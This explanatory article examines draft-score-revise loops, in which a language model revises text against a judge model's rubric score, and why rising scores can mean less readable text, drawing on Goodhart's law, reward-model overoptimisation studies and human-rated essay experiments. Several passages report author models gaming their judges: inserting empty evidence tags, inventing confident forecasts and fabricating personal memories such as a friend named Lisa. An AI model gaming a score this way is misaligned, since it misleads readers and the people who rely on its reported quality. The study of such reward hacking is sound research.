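# Revising drafts against a judge model's score, and why a higher score can mean a less readable text

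## How a draft-score-revise loop works

In a draft-score-revise loop, a language model edits its own work. The model writes a draft, and a judge model, which may be the same model under a different prompt, scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The author model then uses the score to rewrite the draft, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. The score usually rises, but the text sometimes gets worse for readers because the score only approximates their opinion. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less accurate once it is used as a target.

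Take an invented example. Someone wants a paragraph for a general newsletter on how honey bees get through the winter, and the author model produces this:

> Bees do not hibernate. When the weather turns cold, they gather in a ball around the queen and shiver, which keeps the middle of the ball warm. They live on the honey they stored in summer, so if a beekeeper takes too much in August, the colony may starve before March.

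The rubric has four items worth up to 5 points each. The judge model returns 13 out of 20, with feedback: the paragraph gives no temperatures or quantities, never names the behaviour, and needs clearer links and a closing sentence on why the subject matters. The author model revises:

> Honey bees do not hibernate; they survive winter by clustering. Below roughly 14 °C, workers gather around the queen and shiver their flight muscles, which keeps the core of the cluster warm. Stored honey fuels the shivering, and a colony may need 20 kg or more, so beekeepers must leave enough for the bees to survive when they harvest.

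| Rubric item | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Specific detail | 2 | 4 |
| Organisation | 3 | 5 |
| Style | 4 | 4 |
| Total (of 20) | 13 | 17 |

The revision follows the feedback, and a novice beekeeper would find the 20-kilogram figure useful. But it cuts the line about the empty hive in March, which was probably the line most likely to keep the newsletter's readers reading. The rubric has no penalty for that cut.

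### The procedure

The loop needs a task (the request and any source material), an author model, a judge model, a rubric and a stopping rule. It returns one draft with its judge score.

1. The author model writes a first draft from the task. This becomes the current draft.
2. The judge model receives the current draft and the rubric, and returns a score, usually with written feedback.
3. If the stopping rule applies, the loop ends and returns the current draft.
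4. Otherwise the author model receives the task, the current draft and the judge's output, and writes a revision.
5. The judge model scores the revision under the same rubric.
6. An acceptance rule decides whether the revision replaces the current draft. The loop goes back to step 3.

The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, at a target score, or when the score or the text seems to have settled. It doesn't alter either model. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) place such methods under "inference refinement", which changes the output but not the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

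### Self-Refine

The loop's best-known early form dates from the spring of 2023, when Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model do all the work under three prompts: one to write, one to give feedback, one to refine. The prompts contained worked examples, which taught the model to give feedback that named the phrase at fault and a concrete way to mend it. If x is the task, yₜ the draft at round t, fbₜ the feedback on it and M the model, a round consists of two calls:

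fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The feedback call receives only the current draft, while the refining call receives the whole history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

The team ran this for up to four rounds on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now several generations old. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same model's one-shot output. The GPT-4 results differed greatly between tasks, as did the measures the team used.

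| Task | GPT-4 alone (%) | With Self-Refine (%) | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 | Comparisons won, with a model choosing |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 | Comparisons won, with a model choosing |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Comparisons won, with a model choosing |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Variables with apt names, with a model counting |
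| Sentences from 20–30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the concepts |
| Speeding up code | 27.3 | 36.0 | Programs improved |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Problems solved |

The largest gain, on dialogue, was measured by a language model's preferences. Human judges also compared outputs on 150 examples for each of three tasks, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the refined version in 75% of sentiment reversals (against 21% for the direct output), 48% of dialogue replies (against 20%) and 45% of acronyms (against 12%), and the rest were ties. These results support the method, but the judges were the paper's own authors. They noted elsewhere that the refined replies tended to be "more engaging and interesting and generally more elaborate", so they may have been able to guess which reply was which. The longest natural-language outputs in the study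 were short passages, so it offers little direct evidence about essays or reports.

Revision hardly improved math scores because the loop can only fix errors its judge detects, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing from revision alone, gained 4.8 points when it was given an outside signal that an answer was wrong.

### Where such loops run in 2026

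Automated paper writing is one of the clearest current uses of this loop. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, revises finished machine-learning papers. Unusually, its rubric came from a search procedure rather than a person. The procedure tried out criteria until the resulting scores predicted how many citations a paper would collect within a year. A "Reviewer" model scores a paper on those criteria, a "Rewriter" model edits it, and the cycle runs for up to 120 iterations. The Rewriter submits its changes as search-and-replace blocks because it tended to shorten papers drastically when it had to output the full text. Its prompt forbids changes to experimental results, and the software blocks edits to tables.

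NanoResearch takes a topic, runs experiments and writes a paper. In the version Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the draft section by section. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then reviews the draft and Gemini 3 Pro revises it, until it meets preset quality thresholds.

### Choices that change how the loop behaves

Using one model as both author and judge is simpler than using two, but the model may miss the same problems when judging that it missed when writing. It may also show self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text like it, higher than human raters do. Separate models can make up for a weak author. When Madaan and colleagues had the small model Vicuna-13B write first answers to mathematics problems and used ChatGPT to give feedback and refine them, accuracy rose from 24% to 40.5%, though ChatGPT's own rewriting must account for some of the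 gain. Their error analysis suggests using the better model as the judge. Among 35 failures in code and mathematics, the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% and misplaced the error in 33%. In only 6% did the refiner apply good feedback incorrectly.

Loops also differ in what the judge receives. With a shared context, the judge gets the same earlier drafts and feedback as the author, so it can check whether the author dealt with an old complaint, but the history may also influence the score. With a fresh context, the judge gets only the current draft and the rubric, so it reads the text as a new reader would. Self-Refine uses a fresh context for feedback and a shared history for revision. Xu and colleagues cut their reviewer off from the stored skills and memories that other parts of the system use, to keep its evaluation unbiased.

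A judge can return a number alone or a number with comments. A number alone rates the draft but doesn't identify what to change. Madaan and colleagues made a similar comparison between specific feedback, generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and no feedback. The scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0 on sentiment reversal, and 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 on code, where the model did almost as well without specific feedback. Written feedback steers the text more strongly than a number does, so it can make the text worse as well as better. The bee paragraph, for example, gained a sentence about responsible hive management because the judge asked for one.

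The rule for accepting revisions probably matters more than it appears to. The simplest loops accept every revision and return the last one. This fails when fixing one part of a draft damages another, as happened in one of Self-Refine's acronym runs, where successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For that task, Self-Refine kept the highest-scoring version instead. A stricter loop accepts a revision only if it beats the current draft, and a more elaborate one generates several revisions and continues from the best. Zhao and colleagues use this last approach, generating up to three revisions from the top-scoring version of a paper. On borderline submissions, this search raised the average rubric score by 3.33 points, compared with 1.46 without it. Both figures are judge scores, and stronger selection on those scores favours whatever the judge rewards, including features it shouldn't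 reward.

Selection alone does not explain the gains in Self-Refine. When ChatGPT produced four independent answers without feedback, human judges still preferred the refined output to all four.

A loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes its length predictable and limits the computation it uses. The results in *Self-Refine* support a low number, since on the sentence-building task the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, with more than half of the gain in the first round. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the other common option, which is to stop when output quality converges. A loop can also stop when successive drafts barely differ, which doesn't depend on the score. Stopping at a target score is the riskiest of these rules because of how judges produce their scores.

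### How a judge model produces a score

A judge model receives a prompt containing the rubric, the scale and the text, and generates a score as the likely continuation. It produces the number by the same process as any other word, not by counting errors as a spellchecker does. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a typical set-up with a fixed rubric, a student essay and an instruction to return the scores in a compact machine-readable format. Twelve judge models scored 2,377 Portuguese and English essays this way several times, though one model did not score the English essays because its provider had withdrawn access.

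When a rubric has several items, the software adds or averages their scores. If the judge scores them all in one reply, a general impression tends to carry over from one item to the next, so the scores are less independent than they look. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that using a separate call for each criterion roughly halved it.

The score also depends heavily on the judge. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the most lenient of the twelve models averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 below, although all twelve correlated with the human marks about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). A loop set to stop at 700 would therefore stop at quite different drafts under different judges. Updating the judge might also change where the loop stops, since the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points.

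A draft-score-revise loop depends mostly on the judge putting two drafts in the right order, which a plausible-looking spread of marks does not guarantee. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, illustrate this with a marker who gives five essays the correct set of marks in reverse, so the average is perfect but the ranking is backwards. In their tests, recent models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, but their rankings of essays bore almost no relation to the human ones. The human markers hardly agreed with one another on the essays either (a rank correlation of 0.05), so there was little shared ranking for a judge to match, and the result does not show that the models misjudge good prose.

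The judge can instead compare two drafts and pick the better one. This removes the problem of harsh and lenient scales, but it forces a choice even when the drafts are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, shuffling the order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. The test was hard because the pairs were deliberately close in quality, but the late rounds of a revision loop produce similarly close pairs. Yagubyan's simulations suggest that a majority vote needs about 11 repeats to reliably match the 50-run verdict.

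A judge model can give the same text different scores, mostly because of sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. In a small check with 30 items, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the standard deviation of repeated scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the ranking of the average scores held steady. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely fragment, but commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The article attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which affect how many requests the server processes together. This slightly changes how the arithmetic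 is rounded, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied fragments the model picks.

How much a judge's score varies when it rescores the same text depends on the task. In Sunkavalli's data, the standard deviation was about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale, enough for a rule that accepts any higher-scoring revision to accept some by chance. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) describes a steadier case, a Khan Academy prompt that scores one criterion per call. Repeated calls agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete) of 0.89 to 0.97. Agreement with human raters was lower, at 0.56 to 0.75. Averaging several scores makes any judge more consistent, but Sunkavalli found that it doesn't improve accuracy, since the average from a judge that is consistently 150 points too harsh is also 150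 points too low.

### What readability means

Readability is how easily the intended readers understand a text and how willing they are to keep reading it. A readable text needs both. People may understand a safety notice perfectly but stop reading by the second line, or finish a thriller without being able to explain its plot. Readability also depends on the audience, so a paragraph full of temperatures may suit a beekeeper but put off most other readers. Formulas that estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences address only ease of understanding, and only indirectly.

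Readability is different from correctness, polish and literary merit. The bee paragraph would read just as well if its figure of 20 kilograms were wrong. Polish means clean grammar, smooth transitions and an even tone. It helps comprehension up to a point, but a spotless text can still be dull. Literary merit requires originality, voice or lasting interest. A good recipe needs none of these, and some great novels are very hard to read.

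Rubrics often blur these qualities or cover only some of them. The ten-item dialogue rubric in *Self-Refine* did separate "fluent", defined as fluent and easy to understand, from "engaging". The worked example shows why this is sensible, since a bland reply about table tennis got 3 out of 3 for fluency but 2 for engagement and 1 for interest. For code, the same paper measured readability by counting meaningful variable names, comments per line and separate functions. With some randomness in the feedback, the loop scored above human programmers on all three measures. These features plausibly help readers of the code, but a comment that repeats the line below it raises the score as much as one that explains it.

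## Theory of why score and quality can part

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary management, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit it to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The social scientist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart did.

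The law predicts that the judge score will become a worse guide to readability as a revision loop optimizes for it. It doesn't predict how much worse, or whether the text itself will become less readable; both depend on why the score fails as a measure.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but do different amounts of damage.

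The regressional variant comes from ordinary measurement error, so it affects any inexact measure. If a loop picks the highest-scoring of ten paragraphs about bees, it will tend to pick one that is well written and that the judge happened to overrate. The winner is probably better than the average paragraph, but by less than its score suggests.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the text to extremes where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Ordinary newsletter paragraphs with a few exact figures are probably more useful than those with none, so a judge that rewards figures will rank them sensibly. After many revisions, every sentence may contain a temperature or a weight, and another figure no longer helps the reader. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal one to extrapolation.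 Extrapolation is harder to guard against because the measure may have worked well on every text seen so far.

The causal variant arises when someone changes the measured feature directly. Clear essays tend to have explicit links between paragraphs because their writers worked out how the ideas connect. Adding "therefore" and "as a result" to a muddled essay supplies the links but leaves the ideas unconnected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system that revises prompts automatically. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of written rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at its task of identifying defects.

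The adversarial variant involves an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. An author model told to raise its score is in a similar position to the breeders. It might add a sentence claiming that the section meets all the criteria, which could raise the score but would irritate a reader.

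### Score as quality plus error

A small model shows when a rising score is merely disappointing and when it does harm. Write the judge score of a draft as

J = Q + B

where Q is the draft's quality to its intended readers, on the same scale as the score, and B is the judge's error. B is positive when the judge overrates the draft. Suppose that the author model writes n independent drafts and the loop keeps the one with the highest J. If Q and B follow normal distributions (bell curves), the winner's expected quality exceeds that of an average draft by

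m(n) × (var Q + cov(Q, B)) / sd(J)

Here sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and var is its square. The covariance cov(Q, B) is positive if the judge tends to overrate good drafts and negative if it tends to overrate bad ones. m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The formula multiplies two quantities. The first is the amount by which the winner's score is above average, m(n) × sd(J). The second is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, (var Q + cov(Q, B)) / var(J), which gives the predicted increase in quality for each extra point of score.

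The following figures are an illustration with ten drafts, not measurements of any judge.

| Situation | sd of Q | sd of B | Correlation of Q and B | Gain in J | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and error vary equally | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2.18 | +1.09 |
| Drafts are closer in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1.72 | +0.34 |
| The judge also overrates the worse drafts | 0.5 | 1 | −0.7 | +1.14 | −0.21 |

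When quality and error vary equally, readers get half of the apparent improvement. When the drafts are closer in quality, readers get a fifth. In the last row, the score rises by more than a point while the text gets worse, and the person running the loop could not tell from the scores.

Independent error therefore makes gains smaller than the scores suggest, but on average it does not make the selected draft worse than a randomly chosen one. This holds even if the distributions are not normal, because for any given error a better draft is more likely to be selected. Selection lowers quality only if some features raise the judge's score while making the text worse for readers.

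Those features must also have a large enough effect. In this model, quality falls only if the correlation between quality and error is more negative than −sd(Q)/sd(B), which is −0.5 in the last row. If the judge's errors vary less than quality does, no correlation is negative enough, and selection always helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same normal model but assume that quality varies more than error, so quality does not decline in their normal case. That assumption is reasonable for essays by different students but less so for ten versions of one paragraph, which may differ little in quality.

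In their analysis, the correlation between score and quality among drafts that score above some threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while average quality is still improving. A score that separates poor drafts from good ones may therefore be almost useless for choosing between two high-scoring drafts.

Averaging repeated scores can also increase the loss of quality in this model. Suppose random scoring noise makes up 0.3 of the error variance in the last row and averaging removes all of it. The loss then grows from 0.21 to 0.31, because the loop follows the judge's consistent bias more accurately. If the judge's biases were harmless, the same averaging would increase the benefit.

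### What many rounds change

The formula describes a single choice from a batch of independent drafts. In a revision loop, each round starts from the previous winner, so small effects accumulate. Suppose that each round produces two revisions, which vary around the current draft as in the last row of the table, and keeps the higher-scoring one. After ten rounds, the score has risen by about 4.2 and quality has fallen by about 0.76. Choosing once from twenty independent drafts would have raised the score by 1.4 and lowered quality by 0.25. Real loops often converge, so revisions may not vary as much in every round, but repeated selection can still shift a text's score and quality much more than a single selection from a large batch.

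The spreads and correlations also change as the loop runs. A first draft may have a missing step or a confusing opening, so its revisions differ a lot in quality and the judge can detect real faults. Once those faults are fixed, the drafts may differ mainly in features that affect the judge's score. If the spread of quality shrinks to 0.2 while the spread of error stays at 1, quality will decline if its correlation with error is below −0.2. Revising against the same judge could therefore improve a text in the first two rounds and make it worse in the next five.

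Written feedback speeds up both outcomes. In the selection model, good and bad features appear by chance and the judge only chooses among them, whereas written feedback specifies which feature the author model should add. Wahi makes a related distinction between selecting from a fixed generator and repeatedly adapting to a fixed judge, where information about the judge can build up between steps. A revision history lets that information build up within a single loop, because it records which changes raised the score.

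### Over-optimisation curves

The normal model cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, because drawing more drafts increases m(n), which only multiplies the same gain or loss. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this pattern in early and influential experiments at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

They worked with models from the GPT-3 series, which are now of historical interest. Their judges were reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human ratings were expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for people. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by best-of-n selection, which keeps the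 highest-scoring of n answers, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the author model itself. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

Gao and colleagues described these curves with a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gold score changed by

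d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. They chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data also led to better gold scores. A larger author model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

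The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because the distance grows very slowly with n, the return can take a very large number of answers. If the peak came at 100 answers, for example, the gain would disappear at about five million. Choosing the best of three or four drafts is therefore unlikely to do much harm this way, unless the judge is very poor. Repeated revision may move much further from the starting point with the same number of drafts, as reinforcement learning does when each step builds on the last.

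Gao and colleagues argued, as above, that independent normal error alone cannot produce the fall. They thought the extremal variant was mainly responsible and gave answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They had also seen this problem in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

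These well-known curves are limited evidence about prose. The gold model was also a language model, so any mistake it shared with the proxy counted as quality. The experiments also tested selection and training, not revision in response to comments. They do show that a score can be useful at first and harmful later, even when the judge never changes.

Later work found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, with GPT-4 rather than people judging the comparisons. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only exploitable feature.

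In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection gets stronger. It may therefore improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four possibilities.

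Wahi's numerical example shows that the effect of drawing more samples in best-of-n depends on which outputs the judge overrates. The example has five possible outputs of known quality, averaging 0.31 out of 1 when drawn at random. When the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, quality first rises to about 0.68, because best-of-n usually selects a good output. With more samples, it selects the overrated ones more often, and quality falls towards 0.10. When the judge instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, quality falls from the start.

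### When a score stays safe to optimise

Errors that don't affect the ranking are harmless unless the loop stops at a target score. A judge that scores every draft two points too high is badly calibrated but picks the same winner as a perfect judge, as Wahi points out. Errors that change the ranking are still tolerable if they are independent of quality or vary less than quality does.

Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where extreme errors are fairly common and fall mainly on poor outputs, so optimisation drives quality to its minimum. A rubric with a maximum of 20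 points limits how large an error can be, so these results apply only loosely to a judge model, where the nearest equivalent is a trick that earns full marks for a bad text.

A judge model that is accurate on typical drafts can still mislead selection, because the highest-scoring drafts are untypical. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that was correct except among its highest-scoring responses. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. The error matters more with larger samples because the highest-scoring of 50 random responses falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time, compared with about 40% for the highest-scoring of ten.

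The gentler rule, soft best-of-n, picks a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the point where further selection stops helping. It requires true quality ratings for a sample of outputs, because the judge's scores keep rising past that point. For drafts revised against a judge's score, those ratings would ideally come from the intended readers.

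The amount of optimisation that a judge can support also depends on how much it has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain in quality that is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of preference comparisons available. Once K exceeds about log M, more selection has nothing further to draw on. For best-of-n, this means that the number of drafts worth sampling grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The team tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and as many as 8,192 responses per prompt, and the predicted curve fitted well. A prompted judge has no simple equivalent of M, but a similar limit seems likely. If the judge knows little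 about what a newsletter's readers enjoy, asking it to rank a thousand drafts will not supply that knowledge.

Combining several judges helps only where their errors differ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier findings that groups of reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Another approach is to optimise one score within limits set by another, but *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes how errors in the two measures can interact.

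### How the errors could turn against readers

In this model, revision makes prose less readable only if the changes that raise B also lower Q. This could happen in several plausible ways, but they are hypotheses, and some may be too weak to matter.

The simplest hypothesis is that feedback tends to be about what is missing, so revisions add more than they remove. A judge using a rubric can easily detect that a draft lacks a figure or an example, but few rubrics include a check for unnecessary sentences. The bee paragraph grew by about eight words in one round, and at that rate it would go from about 50 words to 130 after ten rounds. Each addition might be sensible by itself, and a thin draft does need more material, so the harm should appear only once the real gaps are filled. If this hypothesis is right, texts should get longer each round, and a firm word limit should prevent much of the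 damage.

An author model can also add visible signs of a quality more easily than the quality itself. For example, it can add headings more easily than it can improve the order of an argument, and confident wording more easily than evidence. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that writes sections of analysts' reports. The system revises reusable writing instructions rather than a single draft, but the pressure to raise a score is similar. Its rubric counted tags that linked statements to evidence. The revised instructions raised the rubric score by 0.26, partly by making the writer put tags in place of the numbers they were meant to support. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no value beside them. The system also invented confident forecasts to satisfy a criterion about style.

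A separate judge preferred the original reports in 88% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner. The team added a check for missing numbers and ran the loop again, which cut the empty tags to about 1%. The judge's verdict hardly changed, because it was also treating the required tag format as an error. The team then explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same stored reports again. The reports revised before the fix now won 51.5% of comparisons, and those revised after it won 77.0%. The loop had evidently improved the reports, but the empty tags had cancelled out most of the improvement. All the verdicts came from language models, so the effect on human readers is unknown.

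The judge's score may also leave out the effort of reading. People have to hold the start of a long sentence in mind until they reach the end, and they can give up at any point. A judge model processes the whole draft, however dense it is, and then returns a score. It may therefore reward extra detail without deducting anything for the added effort. This would produce the negative correlation that the model requires, since dense drafts would gain points from the judge while losing readers. The judge doesn't experience the effort as readers do, but it could try to predict it, because language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about what makes prose tiring, and a rubric can include an estimate.

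Local edits may break the connections between parts of a text. Feedback usually concerns a particular phrase or paragraph, and the author model revises that part. But a later line may answer a question raised in the opening, or a paragraph may rely on a term from the previous page. An edit can improve one sentence but remove the point that the next one responds to. The risk should be greatest when the author model changes a long document piece by piece, as the paper-revising system APRES does with its search-and-replace blocks. A judge that reads the whole draft could notice the break, but a rubric that scores each criterion separately may have no criterion that covers it.

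Finally, the author and judge may favour the same style, especially when they are the same model. The author then tends to produce the phrases and structures that the judge overrates. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge model can share the failings of the model it grades even before optimisation begins, so they build their metric mostly from simple checks that fail in different ways. Experiments on self-preference can measure how strongly judges favour their own style, but this preference harms readability only where readers' tastes differ. If readers also like short paragraphs and plain openings, a revision loop that produces more of them will serve those readers well.

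## Revision loops checked by human raters

People need to rate the successive drafts under the judge's own criteria to find out whether a revision loop improves a text or only its score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to do this, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A paper by Wenda Xu and colleagues from about the same time also found growing score inflation, but it relied mostly on automatic measures.

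### The college essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays students had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old, acted as both author and judge in the same loop, and the judge gave written feedback as well as scores. Each loop ran for five rounds, which produced six versions, including the original.

The rubric had four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, detail, and style. The judge scored each from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall score. The human raters used the same rubric, so different criteria can't explain a gap between their scores and the judge's.

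The team also varied how much history the author and the judge received. Each got either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations. Running all 23 essays through each combination gave 92 sequences per model and 920 revisions across the two models.

The 23 human raters were freelancers, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. They first passed a trial in which they rated essays of known quality. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence. They still read the same stories repeatedly, because each original had 40 revisions across eight sequences, or about five per rater. This may have tired them, but the essays came in random order, so it shouldn't have lowered the scores of later rounds more than those of earlier ones.

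Finally, a second copy of the judge model scored the essays under the same rubric but without any history. Its scores did not influence the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the loop's judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge score then rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both scores kept rising. On the other three items, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

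The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its judge scores were still higher than the human ones, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising by the end. The evidence that a loop can make essays worse therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's gap also depended on how many previous rounds the author and judge received. It was clear when both received the same number, and larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 starting essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected. The team also gave no figure for agreement among each essay's three raters.

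### Two essays, round by round

Pan and colleagues published two complete sequences, both with three rounds of shared history. They show what the judge was rewarding, but they have no human scores, and two examples can't show how common a problem was.

In the GPT-3.5 example, a student describes setting up a choral speaking team whose members failed to turn up for practice. The judge gave these scores, including one for originality, which is not in the printed rubric:

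| Version | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Revision 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Revision 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge's feedback on the original was that it lacked vivid sensory description. Its feedback on the first revision was positive about the description, though there was hardly any more of it. The student's "I felt a shadow enveloping me" had become the less vivid "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". After feedback that the reflection should go deeper, the second revision added two general sentences about trust and collaboration, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. Under the rubric, a 9 requires original ideas and growing insight, while superficial generalisations score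 4 to 6.

The judge returned no suggestions for the second revision, and the author model left it unchanged. The judge then scored the same text lower, with detail falling from 9 to 7, and suggested adding more detail and still more reflection. The fourth revision added more about the student's leadership philosophy and deleted the joke that had ended the original, a casual mention that the team did reach the top three, which was one of the essay's more personal lines. Random variation in the score had led to this round of changes.

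The GPT-4 example began as a short, clumsy essay on happy thoughts that opened with "Everyone longs to be happy." The final version opens with "In the grand waltz of life, we find ourselves in an incessant pursuit" and describes the thing pursued as an "elusive butterfly". The rubric is partly responsible, since its top band for detail calls for metaphoric language. The judge's feedback also included a request for personal examples, so the author model made up a difficult college semester and a friend named Lisa. Invented memories are a serious fault in a college application, but no rubric item covered truthfulness.

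This essay had full marks on every item by the third revision, and its scores stayed at 9 or 10 as later revisions added more metaphors. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when a judge gives nearly every draft the top score. The original was weak enough that some readers might still have preferred a revised version, but the scores no longer helped to choose between the revisions.

### What the history does to the score

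One of Pan and colleagues' results doesn't fit well with their suggestion that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. On that explanation, the judge rates a harmful change as an improvement for the same reason the author made it. But the fresh-context judge was also GPT-3.5 and scored the same essays with the same rubric, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 were unable to detect the faults, that judge should have missed them too.

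The two judges differed only in whether they received the history, so the history probably caused most of the inflation. In terms of the earlier model, J = Q + B, the judge's error B depended on the conversation as well as the text.

One possible explanation is that a judge with the revision history sees its earlier complaint next to the change that answers it, and may reward the draft for addressing the complaint rather than for being better. In the GPT-4 example, the judge praised "the addition of a personal anecdote". A fresh reader would see the anecdote but wouldn't know that it had been added or that anyone had asked for it.

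Earlier scores may also make the judge more likely to score each new draft higher. The judge's prompt says that the writer will improve the essay according to the feedback, and after a rising series of scores, another high score is a likely continuation. Pan and colleagues add a third possibility, that the roles of author and judge become less distinct. As the shared history grows, the instructions that separate the two roles make up a smaller part of each prompt.

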